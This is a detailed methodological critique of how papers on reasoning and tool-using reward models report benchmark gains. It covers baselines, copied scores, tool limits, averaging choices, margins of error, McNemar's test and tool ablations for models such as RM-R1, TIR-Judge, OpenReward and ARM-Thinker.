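Using the wrong model version would not explain RM-R1's low score. Chen and colleagues released two 7B versions. The instruct version scored 85.2%, and the version that started from a DeepSeek reasoning model scored 80.1%. Hu and colleagues name the instruct version in their results and write that they used the released 7B models. For RRM-7B, they list Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model, but the original paper gives DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. This may only be an error in the table.

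The choice of test items alone can't explain the difference in RM-R1's scores either. Hu and colleagues list RewardBench at 2,000 items, although the full set has 2,985. RM-R1's published scores imply about 437 errors on the full set. Even if a subset of 2,000 items contained all of them, RM-R1 would still score about 78%. Averaging the categories differently can't explain the difference, because no average can fall below RM-R1's lowest category score, 74.6%. For RRM-7B, whose lowest category score is 70.4%, a different mix of items could account for the whole difference.

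Hu and colleagues' setup did not lower every rival's score either. Their result for JudgeLRM is within a point of Chen and colleagues'. On PandaLM, a second human-labeled benchmark, they report 77.74% for RRM-7B, about 5 points more than the 72.9% in *Reward Reasoning Model*. RM-R1's lower score probably has to do with how Hu and colleagues ran that model.

The prompt or the way the software read the verdicts could explain the difference. Hu and colleagues write that they followed each model's official setup, but the RM-R1 judgement they print has no task type or criteria and gives its verdict as a bare letter, although RM-R1's prompt asks for the letter in double square brackets. They may have shortened the judgement for print. If the software failed to read a fifth of RM-R1's verdicts and counted them as wrong, RM-R1's score would drop from 85.2% to about 68%. Neither paper contains enough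 detail to confirm this, so the cause is unknown.

The 85.2% in Xu and colleagues' table is weak confirmation of the higher score. They list RM-R1 and RRM among the models they ran themselves, yet both models' scores match those in the original papers to the decimal in all four RewardBench categories. A rerun can reproduce a score exactly if the judge generates text without random sampling, but the match may also mean that they reused the published numbers.

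Whether OpenReward beats RM-R1 on RewardBench depends on which RM-R1 score is used. OpenReward's 77.66% is 9.3 points above the 68.34% that RM-R1 gets in Hu and colleagues' setup and 7.5 points below the 85.2% it gets in Chen and colleagues' setup. Hu and colleagues also report that OpenReward has the best average over RewardBench and PandaLM, 78.54% against 70.52% for RM-R1. Replacing 68.34% with 85.2% would raise RM-R1's average to 78.96%, and OpenReward would lose first place. That calculation mixes two setups, though, and OpenReward might also score higher in Chen and colleagues' setup. RM-R1's training data also overlaps with RewardBench, which may inflate its scores in both setups. Settling the comparison would require running both models with the same scripts and publishing the raw verdicts.

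### Scores copied from other papers

Xu and colleagues copied the scores of some competing models because the models weren't public or would have cost too much to run. Copying can be fairer to those models, since their developers know how to run them and are less likely to use a bad prompt or a faulty parser. But the original test may have used a different format, order or number of runs.

The number of runs per item is easy to overlook when comparing scores. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports 76.6% for J1-8B on the MATH part of PPE Correctness with 32 runs per item, while Xu and colleagues list it at 70.0%. Their scores for RRM-32B on MMLU-Pro and MATH match its published single-run results, but their GPQA score of 68.4% matches the published result from a vote over five runs, not the single-run result of 67.4%.

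Copying also introduces plain errors. Chen and colleagues report RewardBench category scores of 91.3, 79.4, 89.3 and 95.5 for one RM-R1 model with 14 billion parameters. *Reward Reasoning Model* lists them as 91.3, 91.3, 79.4 and 95.5 but keeps the overall score of 88.9. Readers can detect the error because the miscopied scores average 89.4. Xu and colleagues list J1-8B's pointwise score of 58.5% under PPE Correctness in one table and under RewardBench in another.

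A score repeated in several papers can look better established than it is. GPT-4o's 86.7% on RewardBench appears in all three papers, with the same four category scores. *ReasonGRM* (2025) likewise repeats Chen and colleagues' scores for JudgeLRM and the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 models. New measurements would be more informative, because scores vary between papers even for simple models. InternLM2-7B-Reward, a scalar model that needs no judging instructions, scores 87.6% in Chen and colleagues' table and 86.6% in *ReasonGRM*.

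### Baselines that were already out of date

Copying also tends to preserve old rivals. Xu and colleagues' main comparison includes GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both released in 2024. Their separate test on RewardBench 2 includes later models. These are the averages over five subsets, without Ties:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.7% | 3.7 |
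| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 73.4% | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (preview) | 75.9% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | −3.1 |

A paper that tested only against GPT-4o could truthfully report a large lead over a commercial model, but that lead shrinks or becomes a deficit against the newer models in the same table.

An older commercial model is still a useful fixed reference point because many papers include it, and a small open model that comes close to a large commercial one may be the better choice on cost or privacy. But a claim to beat commercial models in general depends on the ones that were available when the paper came out. Hu and colleagues included a recent model, Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025, alongside GPT-4o.

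### The tools and their limits

TIR-Judge's interpreter runs each program separately, so a second program can't use variables from the first. After a crash, it returns only the last line of the error message to the judge. The judge had thousands of training examples from which to learn this behavior and the limit of three calls.

Gemini-2.5-Flash had no such practice. Xu and colleagues ran it with Google's own code-execution service and found that its accuracy sometimes fell when it had tools. They attribute this to the limit on turns, which Gemini sometimes reached before finishing because it made too many calls. Its accuracy on the code in RM-Bench dropped from 80.0% to 69.5% in the pairwise format. If unfinished judgements counted as wrong, failing to finish about 13% of all judgements would be enough to cause this drop.

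A call limit is reasonable, since real users also have to limit time and cost. But it favours a judge trained under that limit over one that wasn't. Testers could reduce this advantage by asking for a verdict after the last permitted call, and by publishing how many judgements each model failed to finish. The three-call limit applied during TIR-Judge's training, and Xu and colleagues don't give a number for the tests.

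For a judge that searches, the collection of documents matters as much as the limit. OpenReward searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, along with indexes of arXiv and of PubMed, a database of medical research. A fixed copy returns the same documents to every judge that sends the same query, so others can repeat the test. But the 2018 copy contains nothing about later events, so if a question concerns an election in 2022, the judge finds no evidence for the right answer and may find outdated evidence against it. Under OpenReward's prompt, the judge must stop after two failed attempts and decide anyway, which leaves it in much the same position as a text-only judge.

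Live search avoids the problem of outdated documents, but its results change from day to day, so two judges tested a month apart may see different evidence. A search may also find the benchmark itself, with its labels. More evidence doesn't always help, as RewardAgent's lower average with Google showed. Testers can use recent documents and still allow exact reruns if they save the pages each search returned and publish the search date.

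The baselines compared with OpenReward did not all have the same tools. RM-R1 and RRM had no search at all. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and the other general models searched through FacTool, a fact-checking toolkit that retrieves documents first and then has the model judge again with the results. OpenReward, by contrast, can read one result before choosing its next query. Hu and colleagues mention Wikipedia and arXiv search as examples of the baselines' tools but don't mention PubMed. If the baselines couldn't search PubMed, part of OpenReward's lead on the medical questions comes from having better sources to search.

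### Accuracy at equal cost

Judges also differ in how much they write. *Reward Reasoning Model* includes a control called DirectJudge, which has the same base models and training data as RRM but gives its verdict without reasoning. On RewardBench, the 7B version of DirectJudge scores 80.2%, against 82.2% for RRM-7B. RRM's reasoning raises accuracy on maths and code from 79.5% to 90.0%, but lowers it on safety from 85.5% to 80.7%. A developer who mainly needs safety judgements would therefore get less accurate verdicts from RRM, even though it generates more text.

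Running a judge repeatedly also uses more compute. A vote over 16 runs raises RRM-7B's score on RewardBench from 82.2% to 84.8%, but takes roughly 16 times as much compute to generate a verdict. Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they increased the limit on the judge's text from 512 to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the same limit in training and testing, so this result doesn't show what happens when a judge is tested with a lower limit than it was trained with.

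Tool calls also use tokens, because the judge has to write the query or program and read the result. Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that TIR-Judge takes no more time than the text-only judges they compared it with. They attribute this to training it on the correct transcripts with the shortest text or the fewest calls. Hu and colleagues report no token or time figures for OpenReward, which reads search results in addition to two answers of about 600 tokens each.

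Without such figures, a reader can't tell whether using a tool is better than running a text-only judge more times. PPE Correctness allows a rough comparison, because Xu and colleagues and *Reward Reasoning Model* both used one random order. On MATH, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scores 94.0% in one run. RRM-7B scores 88.0% in one run and 90.5% with a vote over five runs, which reduces TIR-Judge's lead from 6.0 points to 3.5. On GPQA, where TIR-Judge scores 58.5%, the vote reduces its lead from 0.6 points to 0.2. If TIR-Judge is as fast as Xu and colleagues report, it still leads on MATH when RRM-7B has the larger inference budget.

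The compute needed to rank several answers depends on the number of judgements as well as the compute per judgement. For eight answers, a pointwise judge needs eight judgements. A pairwise judge needs seven comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 28 if every answer is compared with every other. With RRM-7B as the judge, the knockout picked a correct answer to 88.2% of MATH problems, and ratings based on pairwise matches reached 88.5%. If those ratings use all 28 comparisons, they need four times as many as the knockout for a gain of 0.3 points.

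Chen and colleagues point out that, during training, a judge can score one batch of answers while the model being trained writes the next. If writing takes 40 seconds and judging takes 30, each round then takes 40 seconds instead of 70. This makes a slow judge more practical but doesn't reduce the computation required.

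## How scores become a reported gain, and how much may be noise

A gain compares two accuracies, usually those of a new reward model and the baseline it is measured against. The same two accuracies can produce several percentages, and papers don't always specify which one they report. In the formulas below, $a$ is the new model's accuracy, $b$ is the baseline's and $c$ is the chance level, all as fractions between 0 and 1.

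| Measure | Formula | From 60% to 70%, with a chance level of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | $100\,(a-b)$ | 10 points |
| Relative gain | $(a-b)/b$ | 16.7% |
| Error reduction | $(a-b)/(1-b)$ | 25% |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | $(a-c)/(1-c)$ | Rises from 20% to 40% |

The same gain in percentage points gives a larger relative gain when the baseline is weak and a larger error reduction when the baseline is strong. A rise from 90% to 95% is a relative gain of 5.6%, but it halves the errors. Chance-corrected accuracy is 0% for a judge that guesses at random and 100% for a perfect one, which makes it easier to compare benchmarks with two options to those with four.

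### The baseline behind "+16.2%"

Ding and colleagues report that ARM-Thinker improves on its base model by an average of "+16.2%" on reward-modelling benchmarks. The base model averages 47.8% over VL-RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and ARMBench-VL, and ARM-Thinker averages 64.0%, so the gain is 16.2 percentage points. In relative terms, the average score rises by 33.9% and the error rate falls by 31.0%. A reader who took "+16.2%" for a relative gain would expect ARM-Thinker to average only 55.5%. The abstract of the version presented at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026 repeats the claim with the same percent sign.

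The size of the gain depends even more on the baseline than on the formula. The same table in the paper allows these comparisons:

| Baseline | Average accuracy | ARM-Thinker's lead in points | Relative gain | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 47.8% | 16.2 | 33.9% | 31.0% fewer |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 52.8% | 11.2 | 21.2% | 23.7% fewer |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.5% | 5.5 | 9.4% | 13.3% fewer |
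| GPT-4o | 64.9% | −0.9 | −1.4% | 2.6% more |

Comparing ARM-Thinker with its base model measures what the training and tools added. A developer choosing a judge needs a different comparison, because they could use Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer general model of similar size, without further training. ARM-Thinker's 5.5-point lead over Qwen3-VL-8B comes mostly from ARMBench-VL, which Ding and colleagues built themselves. On the two public benchmarks alone, ARM-Thinker averages 63.7% and Qwen3-VL-8B 62.5%.

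Ding and colleagues write that ARM-Thinker surpasses GPT-4o, directly after giving GPT-4o's average of 64.9%, but ARM-Thinker's average is lower. They also mention "multimodal judgment" in that sentence, and ARM-Thinker does lead on the two benchmarks with images, by 2.0 points on VL-RewardBench and 1.3 on ARMBench-VL. It trails by 5.9 points on the text-only RewardBench 2. In the introduction, they more accurately call ARM-Thinker competitive with such models and superior in some cases.

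The 16.2-point figure also averages gains that are hard to compare, because random guessing scores much lower on RewardBench 2. The table below uses a chance level of 25% for all of that benchmark, although its Ties subset works differently.

| Benchmark | Chance level | Gain in points | Base model, chance-corrected | ARM-Thinker, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 50% | 17.7 | 0.2% | 35.6% |
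| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 12.5 | 29.5% | 46.1% |
| ARMBench-VL | about 48.6% | 18.5 | −4.9% | 31.1% |

ARM-Thinker's base model does no better than guessing on VL-RewardBench and ARMBench-VL. ARM-Thinker gains least on RewardBench 2, the only one of the three benchmarks where its base model already did better than guessing. The headline average therefore combines a moderate gain on RewardBench 2 with larger gains on two benchmarks where the model learned a skill it lacked. It would poorly predict how much the same training would improve a model that already judges well.

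Chance-corrected scores are useful for subtraction but not for ratios. On VL-RewardBench, dividing ARM-Thinker's 35.6% by its base model's 0.2% would make ARM-Thinker seem 178 times as good, because the base model scores so close to chance.

### Three denominators in one paper

Hu and colleagues compare OpenReward with other judges in several tables. Three of these tables have an "Average Δ%" column, and the denominator is different in each.

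| Table | Scores | Printed change | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on PandaLM and RewardBench | OpenReward 78.54, RM-R1 70.52 | ↓11.37% | RM-R1's score, the lower one |
| Human evaluation of the judgements | OpenReward 2.78, RM-R1 1.93 | ↓30.58% | OpenReward's score, the higher one |
| Accuracy of a 7B chat model after training with OpenReward | Before 45.93, after 48.03 | ↑4.57% | The score before training |

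In the first row, OpenReward scores 78.54 and RM-R1 scores 70.52, a difference of 8.02 points. Dividing the difference by RM-R1's score gives 11.37%, which is OpenReward's relative gain. But the downward arrow marks the number as RM-R1's shortfall, which is the difference divided by OpenReward's score, or 10.21%. The error is small here because the scores are close. If the human-evaluation table also divided by the lower score, its 30.58% would become 44.0%.

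The first table also mixes units. It gives the drop in RM-R1's score on each benchmark in percentage points, 6.71 on PandaLM and 9.32 on RewardBench, but the last column gives the relative change in the average. A reader comparing these figures could easily conclude that the average fell by more than the score on either benchmark.

Percentages are even less suitable for the human evaluation, because its scale runs from 1 to 3 and even the worst possible judge scores 1. Measured from that minimum, OpenReward scores 1.78 and RM-R1 0.93, so RM-R1's shortfall is 48% instead of 31%. The plain difference between them is 0.85 on a scale two units long, whatever number the scale starts from.

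The 4.57% in the last row is a relative gain, equal to 2.10 points. In the text, Hu and colleagues compare it with 2.57% for RM-R1, which is 1.18 points. Both percentages are correct, but a reader used to accuracy gains in points would think each gain was about twice as large as it is.

### "Up to" claims

Xu and colleagues report in their abstract that TIR-Judge outperforms strong reasoning-based judges by up to 6.4% in pointwise evaluation and 7.7% in pairwise evaluation. "Up to" should mean the largest difference in a set of comparisons, but the abstract doesn't specify which comparisons, and subtracting scores in the main table doesn't reproduce these figures.

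In the pointwise format, the table's only score for a text-only judge trained to reason is J1-8B's 58.5% on PPE Correctness. The four TIR-Judge models beat it by 7.4 to 12.5 points, so 6.4 points can't be the maximum gain. In the pairwise format, no TIR-Judge model leads a text-only reasoning judge by exactly 7.7 points on any of the six benchmarks, and several leads are much larger. For example, TIR-Judge-Distill 8B, which first learned from examples generated by Gemini-2.5-Flash, beats the DeepSeek-based RM-R1 of similar size by 17.7 points on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Its average over all six benchmarks is 8.6 points higher than that of RRM-7B, the best text-only reasoning judge of similar size.

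The claims in the abstract may thus understate the results. They could be relative gains, averages over a different selection, or figures from an earlier version of the table. Finding two scores that differ by the claimed amount wouldn't show where the claim came from, because a table with hundreds of scores contains such a pair for almost any number. For example, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B leads Claude 3.5 on JudgeBench by exactly 7.7 points, but Claude 3.5 is not one of the judges that developers trained to reason about verdicts.

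Choosing which model size to mention has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues report that TIR-Judge-Zero gains 1.2% over TIR-Judge-Distill at 4 billion parameters. The averages over the six pairwise scores differ by about 1.3 points, which is close to the reported gain. But at 8 billion parameters, TIR-Judge-Distill is ahead by 0.2 points. Together, these results suggest that examples from a stronger model made little difference to the average, which is still useful for developers who have no such model.

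Li and colleagues are clearer about their claim that training raised accuracy on tool-call judgements by up to 14.28%. They trained four models, and TRBench-BFCL scores rose by 7.18, 9.55, 9.48 and 14.28 points. They also state the average gain, 10.12 points. The model with the lowest starting score, 57.59%, gained the most. It finished first, at 71.87%, but only 3 to 5 points ahead of the other trained models, so some of its 14.28-point gain reflects its low starting score.

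In the revised version, *ToolRM: Towards Agentic Tool-Use Reward Modeling*, from July 2026, Li and colleagues claim gains of up to 17.94%. The names of the training set and benchmark are the same, as are the two model sizes, but the revised abstract covers discriminative (scalar) reward models as well as the generative ones described in the first.

The new maximum could come from a scalar model. If it does, and if the benchmark still requires generative judges to be right in both orders, part of the rise could come from scalar models' higher chance level. A new generative model or different test items could also explain the rise. The abstract doesn't give the two accuracies used to calculate the 17.94%, and without them the increase from 14.28% is not evidence that the method improved.

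Both abstracts also claim that ToolRM cuts output tokens by over 66%. In the first version, the average critique shrank from 3,211 to 1,111 tokens, a cut of 65.4%. The discrepancy is trivial, and readers can find it only because Li and colleagues reported both token counts.

### A share of a stronger model's score

Xu and colleagues write that TIR-Judge reaches 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 4 on RewardBench 2. The percentage is a ratio of two accuracies, 73.4% and 76.5%. Ratios like this flatter the weaker model, because even a judge that guesses among four responses would reach 33% of Claude's performance. After correction for chance, the ratio is

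$$\frac{73.4-25}{76.5-25}=\frac{48.4}{51.5}\approx 94\%$$

The two scores behind "96% of the performance" look less favourable to TIR-Judge when compared as error rates. TIR-Judge is wrong on 26.6% of the items and Claude on 23.5%, so TIR-Judge makes about 13% more errors.

Claude's reported average of 76.5% should cover the five subsets without Ties, but its scores on them average 75.0%. A score of about 84% on a sixth subset would raise the average to 76.5%, so the number may come from the public leaderboard and include Ties. The averages for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini don't match their five scores either, while those for TIR-Judge and the remaining models do, apart from rounding.

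| Judge | Printed average | Average of the five printed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (preview) | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 73.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 62.3% |

Compared on equal terms, TIR-Judge is 1.7 points behind Claude Opus 4 instead of 3.1, and the ratio of their scores rises to 98%. Its lead over GPT-4o grows from 8.5 points to 11.1, and Gemini ranks first instead of Claude. Xu and colleagues' table therefore makes their own model look slightly worse than it should.

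TIR-Judge averages 96% of Claude's accuracy, but the gap between them varies widely by task. TIR-Judge leads by 9.2 points on maths, where it can run code, and trails by 17.9 on factuality, where a Python interpreter is little help. A developer who needs a judge for factual answers would therefore get far less than 96% of Claude's accuracy.

### Averages that reverse a ranking

Papers can average scores over items, which gives large categories more weight, or over categories, which gives each the same weight. Both methods are legitimate, but they can produce different rankings of judges, as in the VL-RewardBench results by Ding and colleagues.

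| Judge | Hallucination | Reasoning | General | Printed overall score | Average of the three categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward-7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 66.1% | 66.5% |
| ARM-Thinker | 72.0% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 67.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 67.6% | 70.5% | 49.1% | 65.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.3% | 64.5% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 60.9% |

Qwen3-VL-8B is 0.2 points ahead of GPT-4o overall but 1.5 points behind if the categories count equally. It is better only on hallucination items, which make up most of the benchmark and test whether a judge notices claims that the image doesn't support.

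The ranking of ARM-Thinker and UnifiedReward, an earlier reward model for images and text, also reverses, with ARM-Thinker leading by 1.7 points overall but trailing by 2.3 in the equal average. This reversal may come from UnifiedReward's printed overall score rather than the averaging rule. Weights of about 60% for hallucination, 25% for reasoning and 15% for general questions reproduce every other overall score in the table to within 0.3 points, but they would give UnifiedReward about 71%, not 66.1%, and put it ahead of ARM-Thinker under both rules. The printed score may come from another source or contain a mistake. Until someone explains the difference, the table doesn't support a claim that ARM-Thinker is the better judge on VL-RewardBench.

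The headline average of 64.0% combines benchmark scores calculated in different ways. Ding and colleagues average VL-RewardBench by items and ARMBench-VL by tracks, then weight the three benchmarks equally. Counting every item equally would barely change the average gain, reducing it from 16.2 to about 15.9 points.

The choice of weighting matters more for ToolRM. Li and colleagues' 14.28-point gain weights each of the nine parts of TRBench-BFCL by its number of items. If each part counts equally, the model's score rises from 69.33% to 79.77%, a gain of 10.44 points. The model improved most on some of the hardest parts, such as the multi-turn tasks, where it gained 18.6 points. Those parts evidently contain many of the items, because the weighted scores are much lower than the unweighted ones.

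Hu and colleagues weight their three test sets equally, although the medical set is twice as large as each of the others. In their table, DeepSeek-V3.1 without search averages 51.3%, just above chance. Weighting each pair equally instead gives 46.8%, below chance.

An average can also suggest a general improvement when most of the gain comes from a few tests. Ding and colleagues report an average gain of 4.2% on six visual reasoning benchmarks, where ARM-Thinker answers questions instead of judging. The six gains are 0.5, 0.5, 2.2, 2.4, 8.7 and 10.9 points, and the two largest account for 78% of the total.

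### The margin of error on one score

A benchmark contains only some of the items that its builders could have written. With other items of the same kind, a judge would have scored a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger pool and recommends publishing a standard error with every score. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

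$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

The 95% margin is about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If builders drew many test sets from the same pool and calculated this range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the judge's accuracy on the whole pool. ARM-Thinker scored 64.6% on the 1,499 items of ARMBench-VL, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points and a margin of 2.4 points. Its accuracy on the whole pool could plausibly be between 62.2% and 67.0%.

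GPT-4o's score of 63.3% has about the same margin. The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{a-b}=\sqrt{SE_a^2+SE_b^2}$$

This gives a margin of error of 3.4 points, which is larger than the 1.3-point lead. Two equally good judges would differ by at least 1.3 points in nearly half of such tests. ARM-Thinker may be better than GPT-4o on this kind of item, but the result is also compatible with GPT-4o being 2 points better.

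Applying the same calculation to other comparisons separates gains that are clearly real from differences that could be due to chance. The calculation weights all items equally, except in the RewardBench 2 comparison with Claude, where it weights the five subsets equally.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Difference in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARM-Thinker and its base model | ARMBench-VL | 18.5 | ±3.5 |
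| ARM-Thinker and GPT-4o | ARMBench-VL | 1.3 | ±3.4 |
| ARM-Thinker and GPT-4o | VL-RewardBench | 2.0 | ±3.7 |
| ARM-Thinker and GPT-4o | RewardBench 2 | −5.9 | ±3.1 |
| ARM-Thinker and GPT-4o | Average of the three | −0.9 | ±2.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B and Claude Opus 4 | RewardBench 2 without Ties | −1.7 | ±3.2 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B and RRM-7B (pairwise) | JudgeBench | 5.0 | ±6.8 |

ARM-Thinker's gain over its base model is more than five times the margin of error, so chance in the selection of items can't explain it. ARM-Thinker scores below GPT-4o on RewardBench 2, and this is the only difference between the two that exceeds its margin of error. Their averages, 64.0% and 64.9%, are too close to show which is the better judge overall.

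JudgeBench has the widest margin of error because it has only 350 pairs, so a 5-point lead there is 17 or 18 pairs. But TIR-Judge-Zero 8B also beats RRM-7B on the other five pairwise benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' table. If the two judges were equally good and the benchmarks independent, TIR-Judge would win all six about one time in 64. Agreement across benchmarks can therefore support a claim that a single small benchmark could not.

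Weighting subsets equally widens the margin of error because it gives small subsets a large influence. Precise Instruction Following contains 9% of the items in RewardBench 2 without Ties (160 of 1,763) but accounts for 47% of the variance, or squared standard error, of TIR-Judge's average. TIR-Judge leads Claude Opus 4 by 3.7 points on that subset, but its score there has a margin of error of 7.7 points.

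Chance also inflates "up to" claims, because the largest of several gains is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. If Li and colleagues' four models had all truly improved by the same amount, and luck affected each independently, the largest measured gain would be about 1.3 points too high on average. Their largest gain is 4.2 points above the mean of the four, so the models probably did benefit by different amounts. This inflation grows with the number of comparisons, so it is a greater problem when a paper tests many models on many benchmarks.

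The formula breaks down for very small samples. Suppose a judge is right on all of 30 medical cases. The standard error is then zero, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. An exact calculation puts the accuracy anywhere between 88% and 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, warn that the usual margins are too narrow for small tests and recommend other methods. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the factor of 1.96.)

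### Comparing two judges on the same items

The two judges were tested on the same items, some of which are hard for both, but the table's margins for differences treat them as if they had taken separate tests. Miller therefore recommends comparing the judges item by item. Only items that exactly one judge gets right contribute to the difference.

Suppose ARM-Thinker and GPT-4o had divided the 1,499 items of ARMBench-VL in this way (the totals for each judge match the published scores, but the division is invented):

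| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ARM-Thinker right** | 786 | 183 |
| **ARM-Thinker wrong** | 163 | 367 |

Let $n_A$ be the 183 items that only ARM-Thinker got right and $n_B$ the 163 that only GPT-4o got right. McNemar's test compares the difference between these two numbers with the amount that chance would produce:

$$z=\frac{n_A-n_B}{\sqrt{n_A+n_B}}=\frac{20}{\sqrt{346}}\approx 1.08$$

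A difference is usually considered statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good judges would differ by that much less than 5% of the time. The lead in this example falls short of that threshold, even though pairing reduced the margin of error from 3.4 points to 2.4.

ARM-Thinker's lead of 20 items is statistically significant ($z > 1.96$) only if the two judges disagree on fewer than about 104 items, or 7% of the benchmark. Two models that differ so much in size, training and access to tools would probably disagree on far more, so a paired test is unlikely to make the lead significant. Pairing could help when comparing two versions of the same reward model, which tend to make the same mistakes.

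More items would also shrink the margin. Without pairing, it would take about 10,500 items to bring the margin down to 1.3 points, the size of the lead. A paired test would need about half as many if the judges' results were as closely related as in the invented example. Both numbers assume that the lead stays at 1.3 points, and even then the test would miss it about half the time, because the lead would only equal the margin.

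Readers can't run a paired test on published averages because the test requires each judge's verdict on each item. Developers could release those verdicts as a small file. The main results tables by Ding, Xu, Hu, Li and their colleagues don't include margins or the counts needed for McNemar's test.

### Related items, repeated runs and repeated training

The standard error above assumes that results on different items are independent, which is not true of many reward-model benchmarks. PPE Correctness has five pairs for each of its 2,555 prompts, or 12,775 pairs in all, and a judge that misunderstands a maths problem may get all five pairs wrong. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B's score of 75.7% would have a margin of error of 0.7 points if the pairs were independent. The margin would be 1.7 points if the judge always got all five pairs for a prompt right or all five wrong, because the benchmark would then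 in effect have only 2,555 items. The right value lies between the two, and Miller recommends estimating it with clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results for the same prompt.

The nine comparisons per prompt in RM-Bench and the pairs that share a task in TRBench-BFCL raise the same issue. A large number of pairs can make these benchmarks seem more precise than they are.

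A generative judge's random sampling adds further uncertainty. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the judge is right on item $i$. If developers run the judge $K$ times on every item and average the accuracies, the variance of the score is

$$SE^2=\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{K}\right)$$

A score's margin of error comes from the choice of items and from the judge's random sampling, and more runs reduce only the second part. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on half of the items in ARMBench-VL and 40% of the time on the other half. The margin is 2.4 points with one run and 1.6 with five, and it stays above 1.3 however many runs are added. These margins assume that scores are averaged over the runs, which measures the same judge more precisely. Taking a majority vote over the runs would create a different judge.

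None of this covers the randomness of training. Training the same reward model again with the data in a different order would produce a somewhat different model. A claim about a training method should therefore be based on the gains from several training runs. Li and colleagues come closest to this, with improvements in all four models they trained. However, they started from four different models, so the spread of the gains reflects both random variation and differences between those models.

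Hu and colleagues report a significance test comparing two versions of OpenReward, one trained with twice the reward for choosing suitable tools. The two versions averaged 89.60% and 86.90% on the three in-domain test sets, and a two-tailed t-test found no significant difference. Hu and colleagues conclude that the weight of the tool reward matters little.

A calculation from the test items, however, suggests that the 2.7-point difference is more than noise. With 2,000 pairs and equal weights for the three sets, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.1 points, even without pairing. The paper doesn't specify what the t-test compared. If its data were just the three averages for each version, it had little chance of detecting a difference. For a paired t-test on three sets to find a significant difference, the average difference must be at least about 2.5 times the standard deviation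 of the three differences, so missing that threshold is weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

One of the two averages belongs to the standard version of OpenReward, but that version averages 91.33% in the main results, 1.7 points above the higher of the two. If the gap comes from a second training run or a second evaluation, repeating the work changed the score by nearly as much as the effect Hu and colleagues were testing, and possibly by more.

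## How much of a gain comes from the tools

ARM-Thinker's 18.5-point gain on ARMBench-VL is too large to be luck, but it may not come from the tools. A trained agentic reward model differs from its base model in training data, training method and tools, and an ordinary results table shows only their combined effect. Three further comparisons help to separate these effects.

| Comparison | What it measures | Reward models tested this way |
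|---|---|---|
| Base model with tools off and on | What tools add before training | ARM-Thinker, TIR-Judge |
| Trained model with tools off and on | What a trained judge loses when it can't call tools | ARM-Thinker |
| Two models trained on the same data, one of them without tools | What tools add to training and judging together | TIR-Judge and, less exactly, OpenReward |

### ARM-Thinker with its tools switched off

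Ding and colleagues tested ARM-Thinker and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with and without tools on four benchmarks. ARMBench-VL tests judging, and the other three test question answering about large images.

| Benchmark | Base model, tools off | Base model, tools on | ARM-Thinker, tools off | ARM-Thinker, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL | 46.1% | 44.3% | 59.2% | 64.6% |
| V* Bench | 75.4% | 50.3% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
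| HRBench 4K | 69.1% | 60.1% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| HRBench 8K | 64.6% | 51.8% | 70.5% | 73.7% |

ARM-Thinker gains 13.1 points on ARMBench-VL without tools, and switching them on adds 5.4, for a total of 18.5. On V* Bench, it gains 6.8 points without tools and another 4.2 with them. On each of the four benchmarks, between 62% and 71% of the gain remains without tools.

In Ding and colleagues' table, ARM-Thinker without tools scores 13.1 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ARMBench-VL and 5.9 to 7.5 points higher on the other benchmarks. They nonetheless describe it as "comparable to Qwen2.5-VL-7B". A reader who relied on that description would credit the tools with almost all of ARM-Thinker's gain.

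The training data helps explain why so much of the gain remains. About 40,000 of the roughly 46,000 first-stage training examples came from LLaVA-Critic, a general collection of judgements on answers about images, with no tool use. The base model did no better than chance on ARMBench-VL, so ordinary practice at comparing answers had a lot of room to improve it.

The split also depends on which change comes first. Giving the base model tools lowers its score on ARMBench-VL by 1.8 points, and training then raises it by 20.3. Counted in this order, the tools have a negative effect and training accounts for more than the whole gain. Both calculations are correct, because the tools help only a model that has learned to use them. The difference between their effects on the two models is

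$$(64.6-59.2)-(44.3-46.1)=5.4+1.8=7.2\ \text{points}$$

The 5.4-point gain exceeds the margin of error of about 3.5 points. The 4.2-point gain on V* Bench amounts to only eight of its 191 questions, so it could be due to chance, although the tools also helped on both versions of HRBench.

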